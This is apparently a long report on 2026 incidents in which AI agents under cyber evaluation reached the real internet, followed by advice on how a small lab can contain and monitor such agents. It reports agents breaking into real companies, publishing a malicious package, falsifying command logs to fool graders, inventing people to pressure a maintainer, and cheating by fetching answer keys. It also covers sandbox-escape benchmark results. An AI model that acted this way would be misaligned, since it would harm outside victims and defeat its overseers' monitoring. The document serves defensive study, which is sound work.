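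The agents also learned to falsify the record of their own commands. The reviewers found clear signs of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. According to OpenAI's report, none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, although the reviewers saw agents try this only in small, obvious ways that left traces of how they had set it up. The reviewers could not rule out subtler attempts.

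OpenAI set the review's dates, June 26 to July 13, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's investigation and remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the reviewers state that, apart from the places they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts too long for people to read. That model had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers caution that it made mistakes and might have misled them. Their remit also excluded why OpenAI's staff let a flagged run continue on June 27, so the explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

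### One testing firm, three companies

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. The search began on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. All six runs used a test environment belonging to Irregular, the outside security firm. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the connection.

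In four of the runs, the invented company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and broke into its systems, where it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the target was real but carried on. This was the most serious of the three incidents.

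In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the agent used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

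In the remaining run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its practice target either. It scanned about 9,000 outside addresses and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic takes this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better, but admits that three incidents are too few to show it.

Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the victims on July 27, four days after the search began. Neither of the two victims it first managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic concedes that either company could have caught the problem earlier by checking every possible internet connection before the tests, watching the logs during them or reading more transcripts afterwards.

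Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, adds a fourth incident that the original search missed. It dates from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The original search relied on AI agents to pick out the relevant runs, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR to review, so preparing for an outside review uncovered an incident before the review began. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude went through those and found nothing else as serious.

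The year's incidents seem unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful new models, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions that some commentators suspected this. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved, and an amateur traced one of Anthropic's incidents from the outside. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that a member of Swarmchasers, a Discord group that hunts for traces of AI agents on the open web, had correctly identified the malicious package by early September.

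Irregular was testing models for other companies in the same environment, and on July 29 it told OpenAI about an incident with OpenAI's models. In a post of August 4, OpenAI (2026) describes nearly the same sequence as Anthropic's worst case. The prompt said there was no internet access, the fictional target shared its name with a real site, and the model broke into that site and used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

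Two days later, Meta gave reporters a brief statement, carried in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). The other details come from unnamed sources. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed, and that no model had escaped from a sandbox.

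A single open connection had therefore affected tests for three of the largest AI developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that no issues remain unresolved. The firm added safeguards to the environment and promised a white paper on containment. Anthropic said it would monitor transcripts continuously and check its vendors more rigorously. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's, that METR would publish its risk assessments, and that Anthropic was in early talks with several other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

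### Open internet at the UK institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, using seven models over 122 runs. The UK institute deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also had the developers' filters switched off. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

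Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

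On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines, a far quicker response than OpenAI's. But the agents had been misbehaving for about three days. AISI did not monitor the evaluation itself, and its general security monitoring caught the traffic by chance.

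AISI found no evidence of real-world harm "to the best of our knowledge", according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). The margin was small in some cases, where the outcome depended on whether a stranger was suspicious enough.

AISI lists several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. The prompt listed some systems as off limits but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It is now adding them to its cyber ranges, along with live monitoring that can block an action, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. AISI also plans an independent review by METR.

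### The incidents side by side

| Test | Internet access intended? | What failed | Who noticed | How long it took | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in-house | No, only packages through an internal service | Unknown flaws in the package service; staff let a flagged run continue | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | 11 days from the July 8 escape to shutdown | Break-in at Hugging Face; stolen credentials, code and private data |
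| Anthropic, at Irregular | No | An open connection that neither company had checked | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | About three months for the April runs, seven for January's | Access to several organisations' systems; malicious package on 15 machines |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | No | Misconfigured internet access | Irregular told OpenAI | Not stated | Break-in at one website |
| Meta, at Irregular | No | Misconfigured internet access | Not stated | Not stated | Break-in at one company, reportedly with changes to its systems |
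| AISI, in-house | Yes | No limits on use of the internet; no live monitoring | AISI's security team | Three days to notice, an hour to stop | None found |

Most of these incidents involved an unsolvable or broken task. OpenAI's agents had impossible targets, some of AISI's had a faulty prompt, and in two of Anthropic's first three incidents Claude couldn't reach the machine it was supposed to attack. Broken tasks don't fully explain the failures, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Still, a group with ten tasks can check by hand that each one works, which is much harder with 898.

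### Whether a careful small group could have avoided this

Some of these failures seem to mean that volunteers have no chance of testing dangerous agents safely, and others only that the professionals were careless. An analysis republished by EDRM (2026), an organisation for people who handle electronic evidence, warns against treating the incidents as one repeated failure, because different controls failed. It adds the case of Kimi K3, whose test had an overly permissive allowlist.

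The Irregular incidents are the best evidence that the failures were basic. Before a test starts, someone can try to reach an outside address from each machine the agent will be able to use. This takes minutes on a small network, and it would very probably have revealed the connection. A volunteer who builds the whole sandbox also avoids misunderstandings with a host. A group that borrows someone else's environment still faces that risk, so it should run the check itself, whatever the host has promised. Sharing a sandbox let one mistake affect three of Irregular's clients, but it also meant that Irregular could tell OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic.

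AISI's incident supports the same conclusion. AISI had chosen not to isolate its agents from the internet, so they did not have to break out of isolation to reach it. A small group could load the tools beforehand and disconnect the machine. Its tests would be less realistic and might understate what a connected attacker could do, but few volunteer projects need that realism enough to put a stranger's software at risk.

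The Hugging Face attack supports the pessimistic reading much better. OpenAI had a security team, monitoring and network controls, but its agents found flaws that the software's developer didn't know about and that volunteers couldn't have fixed beforehand. The rebuilt package service contained the agents for only about two days.

Some of the mistakes were ordinary. Many test runs shared one set of credentials for the package service. Staff let a suspicious run continue. On July 19, agents took over a machine through a flaw that was already public. The agents got out through the package service, which a small group doesn't have to run because it can copy the packages it needs into the sandbox before the test. When an agent tried to reach the internet directly on July 9, the network controls stopped it. This is some evidence that a fully disconnected sandbox would have held, but it isn't very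 strong, because the agent found an easier way out and had no reason to keep attacking the network controls.

Stricter instructions would take fewer resources than any of this and would probably help, but they may not be enough on their own. OpenAI found in early experiments that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the harness and system prompt of its commercial products. Anthropic and AISI both suspect that clearer rules about what was off limits would have helped, and a small group should write such rules. But ExploitGym's instructions were already clear about which method counted, and a hundredfold reduction from 700 attacking agents would still leave seven.

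Small groups can't rely on running only a few tests to stay safe either. At AISI, nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, about one in five. If runs were independent, a group making just five under the same conditions would have about a 70% chance of at least one such incident. The true figure could be lower, because some agents built on what others had left online, so the runs weren't fully independent. Scale still matters, since 1,200 agents working together achieved things that one agent probably couldn't, but a student society won't launch tens of thousands.

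The professionals' resources made the most difference in discovering the problems. There is no sign in any of these cases that the people running a test caught the problem by watching it. OpenAI and AISI had separate security teams whose general monitoring picked up the traffic, and Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts. A student society that made Irregular's mistake would have had none of these resources, and since two of Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed either, quite possibly nobody would ever have known. Prevention takes few resources, but that is only reassuring if the group does the checks every time, because it probably won't get a second chance to find the error.

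The pessimistic reading will also get stronger with time. OpenAI's research model, which nobody can download, did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary commercial model with its safeguards off, reproduced one of the central steps of the attack after other agents had shown how. If open-weight models continue to lag by as much as they do now, one about as strong as Sol should be available around the start of 2027.

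## Can a small group keep a capable agent contained?

A small group can probably contain an agent as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol if the test can run on a sealed network. The software is free. Cutting every route to the internet protects outsiders more than any other control does, and it is one of the cheapest controls. The hard parts are getting the configuration right every time and giving up tests that need a live connection.

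### Tools, host and network

The protocol that comes with AISI's Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit treats tools, host and network separately, because a sandbox may be strict about one and lax about another.

Restricting tools works best for agents that need few of them. A model that can only call a calculator can't attack anyone. But a hacking agent needs a command line, and with one it can write most other tools itself, so withholding them achieves little. The tester can still leave out an email account or a payment card. According to AISI's documentation, the command line is one of the standard Inspect tools that require a sandbox.

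Host isolation protects the machine that runs the sandbox and everything else on it, such as transcripts and saved passwords, while network isolation protects everyone outside the lab. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox onto a computer with no network connection can wreck the lab's work, but it can't reach other computers, such as those in a hospital.

The toolkit has three plugins. Docker Compose runs a few containers and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes handles larger simulated environments, and Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. AISI intends the technical lead to agree on the precautions for each evaluation with a senior person accountable for the risk. In a volunteer group, one person may hold both roles, so a second member should probably have to approve each test.

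### From containers to unplugged machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, especially its kernel. The kernel, the core of an operating system, gives programs access to memory, files and the network, and keeps those programs apart from one another.

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the system, but the program still uses the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel, or a careless setting, can let an agent escape. A hardened container adds a layer between the agent and the host's kernel. Kubernetes' *gVisor Isolation* describes a popular version, gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and intercepts the agent's requests before they reach the real one. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Docker, the company behind the best-known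 container software, now runs each of its sandboxes for AI agents in a small virtual machine.

| Barrier | What it protects | Main weakness | Cost | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host, against accidents and weak agents | Shares the host's kernel; one bad setting can undo it | Free; runs on a laptop | Basic command-line skills |
| Hardened container | The host, with an extra layer in front of its kernel | Some programs run slowly or not at all | Free; some loss of speed | Moderate; someone must confirm that the extra layer is active |
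| Virtual machine | The host, through a separate kernel | Hypervisor flaws, shared folders, open network links | Free software; more memory and slower starts | Moderate, or high for a network of several machines |
| Physically disconnected machine | Everyone outside the room | Doesn't protect the machine itself; people still carry files in and out | A spare computer and a lot of inconvenience | Little to set up, then constant discipline |

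*Sandboxing Agent Code* (2026), a page from an online course, recommends containers for ordinary disposable jobs and virtual machines for higher-risk code. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports stricter advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove privileges the program doesn't need. Big cloud companies typically use small virtual machines or gVisor, but much of the free software for AI agents still relies on plain Docker containers. A volunteer who follows the first tutorial they find will therefore often get the weakest barrier in the table.

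A group can combine these measures by running virtual machines on a computer that is disconnected from the network. The virtual machines protect the group's own records, while the lack of a connection protects strangers.

### How well containers hold

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and AISI tested whether models can break out of containers. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 capture-the-flag tasks, and in each one they gave the container a known type of weakness. Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs a single container, and six the kernel. The tasks range from mistakes a professional could exploit within half an hour to problems that AISI estimates would take an experienced professional an hour or two.

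Testing escapes safely requires a second sandbox around the first. The researchers put each container in a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities and stored the flag in the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent that retrieved the flag had escaped the container but was still inside the virtual machine. The agents had a command line and were told to escape, but not which weakness to look for.

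Each model had five attempts at each task. The limit per attempt was 2.5 million tokens in the original tests and 100 million for models released later. The percentages for the later models are calculated from their numbers of failed runs, assuming 90 runs per model.

| Model | Token limit per run | Runs in which it escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (open weights) | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
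| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

In the original tests, the best models usually escaped when someone had given the container too much power over its host. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such mistakes are easy to make in developers' tools and improvised test harnesses. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium-difficulty tasks, and no model solved any of the hardest tasks. Within months, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failed runs, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it during an attack.

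Some of the improvement came from the larger token limit, since success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. A low score doesn't always mean a lack of skill. GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92% of its failed runs, and it used language that resembled a refusal in almost half of all its runs. A version with its refusals removed might do better.

Every task contained an already documented weakness, so these results don't show that an agent can leave a well-configured, up-to-date container. But researchers keep finding new weaknesses, and a volunteer who hasn't installed recent updates may be running software with one of them without knowing it. The benchmark's own setup also had flaws. During development, agents found four unintended ways out, two of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat plain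 Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

There is less evidence on virtual machines. The study excluded attacks on the hypervisor, so its benchmark can't show how often a capable agent would get through one. Some agents made the whole virtual machine unresponsive. The researchers count a crash as a failure because they expect it to attract attention in real use, but one in an unattended student lab might go unnoticed.

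The open-weight models in the study, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025, so their results probably understate what Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 could do. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison (2026), believes even an open-weight model from 2025 with a harness built for hacking could have managed the kind of escape OpenAI suffered. GPT-OSS-120B's 16% is weak support for this, since it came mostly from the easy tasks and the researchers used a fairly simple harness. Still, the result suggests that a group with a badly configured container shouldn't count on a weak model to stay inside.

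A small group can run SandboxEscapeBench on its own sandbox design. The benchmark works on ordinary hardware, and many runs in the original tests cost about a dollar. However, the paper's set-up gives agents internet access, which a small group should remove first.

### What an agent can learn without escaping

An agent can also learn a lot about its testers without leaving the sandbox. For AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform and asked it to find out how and why it was there. At first they blocked all network access except to internal services that connected the agent to language models.

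The agent identified AISI from names in the network settings and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It also identified the cloud provider and hardware. An internal service returned a list of more than a thousand models that AISI had modified, and the agent used their names to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same information.

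A volunteer's laptop would probably reveal more to an agent than AISI's platform did. The username often contains the owner's name, and the machine may hold family photographs and saved browser passwords. The agent can't send any of this to anyone if the sandbox is sealed, but otherwise it might include private information in a request to an outside website, either through its own reasoning or by following instructions on the website.

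OpenClaw inferred that it was being evaluated, which could make the test results less reliable. An agent that knows it is being evaluated may behave better than usual or deliberately underperform. Removing every clue may not solve this problem, because an unnaturally empty computer is also a clue. A small group should still use a fresh machine with made-up usernames, mainly to protect its members' privacy.

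### Kimi K3 and the open route to GitHub

The incident closest to a small group's situation happened at Frontier Security, an American start-up that was using AISI's free Inspect software to test Kimi K3 on defensive security tasks. Frontier expected the sandbox to prevent outside access, but its network settings let some traffic out, including connections to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent examined its surroundings, noticed that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's official files and searched them for solutions.

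In the incident Frontier reported on August 6, 2026, the agent used a connection that was already open, though many headlines said a Chinese model had broken out of a British government sandbox. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) calls the incident "just a leak and a model willing to walk through it". The agent attacked nobody, but this is poor evidence of restraint. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that the answers were freely available, so the agent didn't need to hack anything to get them.

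Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told WIRED that the company had found a leak in the sandbox, but that Kimi's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails than other models have. He went further in a Bloomberg interview, carried in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), saying the missing guardrails made Kimi "a very good hacking model".

The incident supports the claim about the leak much better than the claim about the model. Models commonly look up answers, and downloading an answer key takes little hacking skill. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least sometimes, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Frontier warned that other strong models with similar access could find the same shortcut, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's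 *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*. Frontier's statement that the model is already available to "adversarial actors", from a post quoted in ChinaTechNews' *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China's Kimi Broke Out* (2026), is better supported.

AISI rejected the criticism of its software, and a spokesperson told WIRED that Frontier's claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible". AISI says that Inspect is free, open-source software, that users are responsible for configuring it, and that AISI has published detailed guidance. Frontier replied that it had left Inspect's default settings unchanged, as 衡宇 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*, an article on the Chinese site Sina.

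Both statements could be true, because it isn't always clear whose default applies. In Inspect, the benchmark's creators can supply the file that sets the network rules, so a tester who downloads a benchmark and changes nothing may be using settings that AISI never chose. The published accounts don't show whether this happened at Frontier.

Default internet access also varies widely between products. METR runs Inspect through its own platform, Hawk. Hawk's usual Kubernetes sandboxes give an agent no internet access unless the task's settings enable it, according to METR's *Sandbox network isolation*. METR warns that this guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of sandbox and that users should verify the isolation themselves. Novita AI's commercial sandboxes can all reach the internet until the customer turns the connection off, according to the company's *Sandbox internet access*.

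Even a cautious default may allow too much for a hacking test. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* advises staff to start with a profile that blocks everything except common development services. This is sensible for someone who wants help writing code, but GitHub is one of the most common development services, so the profile would probably have allowed the same shortcut. An allowlist for a hacking test should contain only what the test needs, which is often nothing.

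Frontier recommended blocking the network by default, keeping any allowlist short and checking what the model did as well as its final answer. A small group can do all of this, and it can also check for open connections, which Irregular's tests had failed to do. AISI is right that users are responsible for their own settings, but if a security company can misunderstand its sandbox, a student society can too. Free software for dangerous tests should therefore make an open connection hard to miss.

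### A design for a four-person university lab

Suppose four researchers want to measure how well an open-weight model performs on 40 public hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. None of the tasks needs the internet. Their lab has a modest budget and one member who is comfortable administering Linux machines.

The lab uses three computers and a small network switch, with no connection to the university's network. The model server holds the weights and only reads and writes text. The controller runs Inspect and stores the transcripts. The sandbox host runs the virtual machines where the agent's commands take effect. The controller can open connections to the other two computers, but the sandbox host can't open a connection to the controller or the model server. If an agent breaks out of its virtual machine, it reaches only the sandbox host, which has no transcripts to alter, no model to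 copy and no internet access.

The researchers download the weights, software and tasks on another computer, check that the files match the publishers' originals and carry them across on a drive. They then remove or disable any wireless hardware in the three machines.

Each attempt gets a new virtual machine with a container inside it, and the controller deletes both afterwards. Attempts share no storage, so agents can't leave each other notes the way OpenAI's agents did. The practice server is another virtual machine on the same private network. The lab installs the latest updates before it seals the network, and does both again before each new series of tests.

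Hacking agents often try to install extra software. The lab watches a few trial runs to see which packages they request, then copies those into the sandbox in advance. An agent will sometimes request a package that isn't there, which may lower its score, but the lab avoids the risk of a live package service like OpenAI's.

No real password or key goes into the sandbox. A hosted model makes this harder because its paid account has a secret key. Docker keeps that key on the host and adds it to requests after they leave the virtual machine. This lab runs its model locally, so it doesn't need a key. The tasks use invented usernames, company names and email addresses, and the researchers make sure that none belongs to a real organisation.

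Before the first run, someone who didn't build the system checks it:

1. Start an attempt with exactly the settings the agent will have, but with a person typing the commands.
2. From every machine the agent could control, including the practice server, try to reach several outside websites by name and by numerical address.
3. Try to reach the sandbox host, the controller, the model server and anything else in the building.
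4. Run a known solution to each task, to confirm that an agent can solve it without the internet.
5. Repeat all of this after any change to the software, the tasks or the network.

Checking the solutions improves safety as well as the science, because many of the summer's incidents began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. Marchand and colleagues wrote solution scripts for all 18 of their tasks for a similar purpose. If the benchmark's creators publish such scripts, the lab can check the solutions in a day or two, but it needs to remove the scripts from the sandbox afterwards.

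The cost depends mostly on the size of the model. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the 200 attempts would use at most 500 million tokens. Assume that they take 60 hours of computing, including false starts, and that a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory rents for $3 an hour. The rental cost in dollars is then

number of cards × 60 × 3

Rental prices change often, so readers should substitute a current one. Kimi K3 needs by far the most cards. The 96 weight files on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* download page total roughly 1.6 terabytes, which in practice requires three servers with eight cards each. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives a July 2026 price for the hosted version of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The estimate below assumes that 90% of tokens are input.

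| Model | Cards | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on one card | 1 | $180 |
| Larger model on one server | 8 | $1,440 |
| Kimi K3 on rented servers | 24 | $4,320 |
| Kimi K3 through a hosted service | None | Up to $2,100 |

The cost figure for the hosted model is an upper limit, because many attempts end early and providers often charge less for text the model has already read. The sandbox host and controller add little to the cost, since both can be ordinary desktop computers.

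Most university labs could afford any of these, but the fully sealed design requires running the model on the lab's own hardware. With a rented server or a hosted service, only the controller needs an internet connection, so an agent would have to break out of the virtual machine and take over the controller to get online. This setup relies on software for isolation instead of a physical disconnection, but it is a reasonable compromise for a lab that wants to test Kimi K3, provided that the controller can contact only the model's address.

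Staff time will probably cost more than the computing. The lab's Linux specialist might need a couple of weeks to build the system, and the rest of the group has to understand it well enough to notice a mistake. Containment is harder for a volunteer collective with members in several countries, because remote access requires a network connection to the machines. Such a group would do better to have one member run the tests and send the results to the others.

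This design would have blocked the routes the agents used in all of the summer's incidents, but it doesn't guarantee containment. Somebody may plug in the wrong cable to install an update, or carry a file with working attack code out on a drive. The agent might also persuade a tired student to do something for it, a risk SandboxEscapeBench didn't measure.

### What a sealed lab can't test

Many evaluations need services that the tester doesn't control. AISI's examples are agents that read hostile web pages, browse documentation, use code repositories or work with other companies' tools. A lab can copy documentation and a few websites into the sandbox, but it can't copy the whole web, and a capable agent may notice the difference.

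Working offline limits autonomy tests the most, because the lab would have to imitate the banks and cloud services an agent might use, and the results would partly depend on how convincing the imitations were. The lab can still run part of a self-copying test by asking the agent to install a small model on a second virtual machine, which shows whether it has the technical skill. But a test on three isolated computers can't measure whether the agent could find a server on the internet to run on and stay there undetected.

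The design also excludes attacks on people. At AISI, an agent tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and testing for that behavior requires a maintainer the agent can talk to. Another model can play that role, but it may be easier or harder to fool than a person.

Scores on public tasks can be misleading even in a sealed sandbox. Cutting the internet connection stops an agent from looking up the answers, but the model may have seen them during training.

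A small group that wants to run one of these tests could limit the agent to a short allowlist, such as a single documentation site. Each allowed site weakens the containment, because many websites let visitors post text, and an agent could use one to send data out or leave instructions for later runs. Tests that need the open internet also need someone who watches the agent and can stop it, because no sandbox setting can replace that person.

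## Would a small group notice what its agent did?

A small group that uses a sealed sandbox would probably notice what its agent did if it monitored the network. Nothing in the sandbox should try to connect to the outside, so a simple rule can raise an alarm at every attempt. Noticing is much harder if the group allows some connections, because someone then has to tell an ordinary download from an attack. Well-funded organisations failed to do that in 2026, and a small group that only looks at its agent's test scores would almost certainly fail too.

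### What to record

Singh and colleagues say a sandbox should preserve evidence such as software versions, random seeds, measurements, faults and human interventions. For a hacking test, this means roughly six records.

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Every message, reasoning step, command and result, with times | What the agent tried, and its stated reasons |
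| Activity on the sandbox machine | Programs started, files changed, logins | Whether the transcript matches what happened |
| Network traffic | Time, source, destination and size of every connection, including blocked ones | Whether anything left the sandbox |
| Configuration | Network rules, prompts, tools, task versions, token limits | What the agent could have reached |
| Model version | A fingerprint of the weight files, any retraining, the settings used | Which model did it, and whether others can repeat the run |
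| Interventions | Who approved, paused or stopped a run, and when | Whether people responded properly |

Singh and colleagues argue that a claim is only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on. A group with perfect transcripts and no network records can describe what its agent appeared to do but can't show that nothing left the test environment.

Every run also needs its own label and its own credentials. Shared credentials, like those in OpenAI's tests, can't identify which agent used them.

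### Keeping the log away from the agent

In the four-person lab described earlier, the controller stores the transcripts, so an agent in the sandbox can't edit them. But the transcripts include whatever output the sandbox sends back, and an agent that has taken over the sandbox can falsify that output before the controller records it.

OpenAI's agents tried this in July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside reviewers, describes it as part of a days-long effort to get the scorer to accept cheating. A volunteer skimming such a transcript could easily have been fooled.

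The group therefore needs a second record that doesn't depend on the sandbox. The lab could add a cheap fourth computer that only receives data, and a network switch that sends it a copy of all traffic. The controller can also copy the sandbox machine's activity log every minute or so. An agent that broke out of its virtual machine could falsify later entries, but not the copies already on the controller.

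Groups should keep these records for a long time, probably at least a year. Anthropic found its January incident seven months later, in August, and could do so only because it generally stores the records of its benchmark tests. That is the longest known delay among the summer's cases. Text takes up little space. At about four characters per token, an attempt that uses 2.5 million tokens produces at most 10 megabytes, so 200 attempts fit on a memory stick. Full copies of network traffic can be far larger, so a group might delete those after a few months and keep only the list of connections.

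The archive can itself be dangerous, since it may contain working attacks and, after an escape, other people's passwords. The group should encrypt it and make one named person responsible for it. In a university lab, that person should not be a student who is about to graduate.

### Logging, live monitoring and later review

Logging only records what the agent did. In live monitoring, a person or program checks that record during the run and can intervene. Reviewing it after the run can reveal an incident and help the victims, but it can't prevent the harm.

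A small group may have very little time to notice what its agent did. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published reached all 15 of its victims within an hour, so someone who read the transcript the next morning would have been too late. But Anthropic says the runs in its four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person checking every few hours might have interrupted some of them.

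Few testers were watching what their agents did. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, except for some high-risk tests. At AISI, the security team's alert was about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the alert might have come later or not at all.

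Anthropic has since built a live monitor for its own tests. When an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. This order matters for small groups because the protection doesn't depend on how quickly that person responds.

### How many runs before something goes wrong?

A group might think it can do without live monitoring because it plans only a few runs. The earlier formula for accidents across organisations can test this. With an independent probability p of an incident in each run, the chance of at least one in N runs is

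1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, a group that does 20 runs has about an 82% chance of at least one incident. Anthropic's original search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the chance is less than 0.1% in 20 runs and only about 35% in 10,000.

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, mainly because the two organisations counted very different things. AISI gave every agent open internet access and a hard task, while Anthropic counted all the runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, including many in which Claude may never have had a working connection.

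Neither rate is a good forecast for a student society. Mythos 5 produced nine of AISI's ten bad runs. The other six models had one bad run in 79, and at that rate 20 runs would have about a 22% chance of including at least one. The runs also influenced one another. When incidents cluster like this, the formula overstates the chance of having at least one, though a group that has one may have several. Anthropic's rate is, if anything, too low, because it counts only the incidents its search found, and the search missed one.

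The comparison still helps with planning. In 200 attempts, the four-person lab would almost certainly have an incident at AISI's rate, but less than a 1% chance of one at Anthropic's. Whether the agent has a working internet connection probably matters far more than whether the group makes 20 runs or 200.

The same formula gives the chance of at least one unnoticed incident if p is replaced with p(1 − d), where d is the fraction of incidents that monitoring catches. At AISI's rate, that chance over 20 runs is 57% if monitoring catches half of incidents and 15% if it catches 90%.

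Even if a group sees no incidents in 200 independent runs, the true incident rate could be as high as 1.5% per run, at the 95% confidence level. This limit assumes that the group would have noticed every incident.

### Reading transcripts with a language model

Nobody in a four-person lab has time to read 200 long transcripts closely, but a language model can do a first pass. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with Inspect Scout, a free companion to Inspect. The paper's writers include people from AISI, CAISI and METR.

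Their worked example covers 40 hacking tasks on which a model had done surprisingly badly. They read some transcripts by hand and noticed that the model sometimes refused to continue. They then searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed those phrased differently. So they had a language model read each whole transcript and sort it into one of four defined categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

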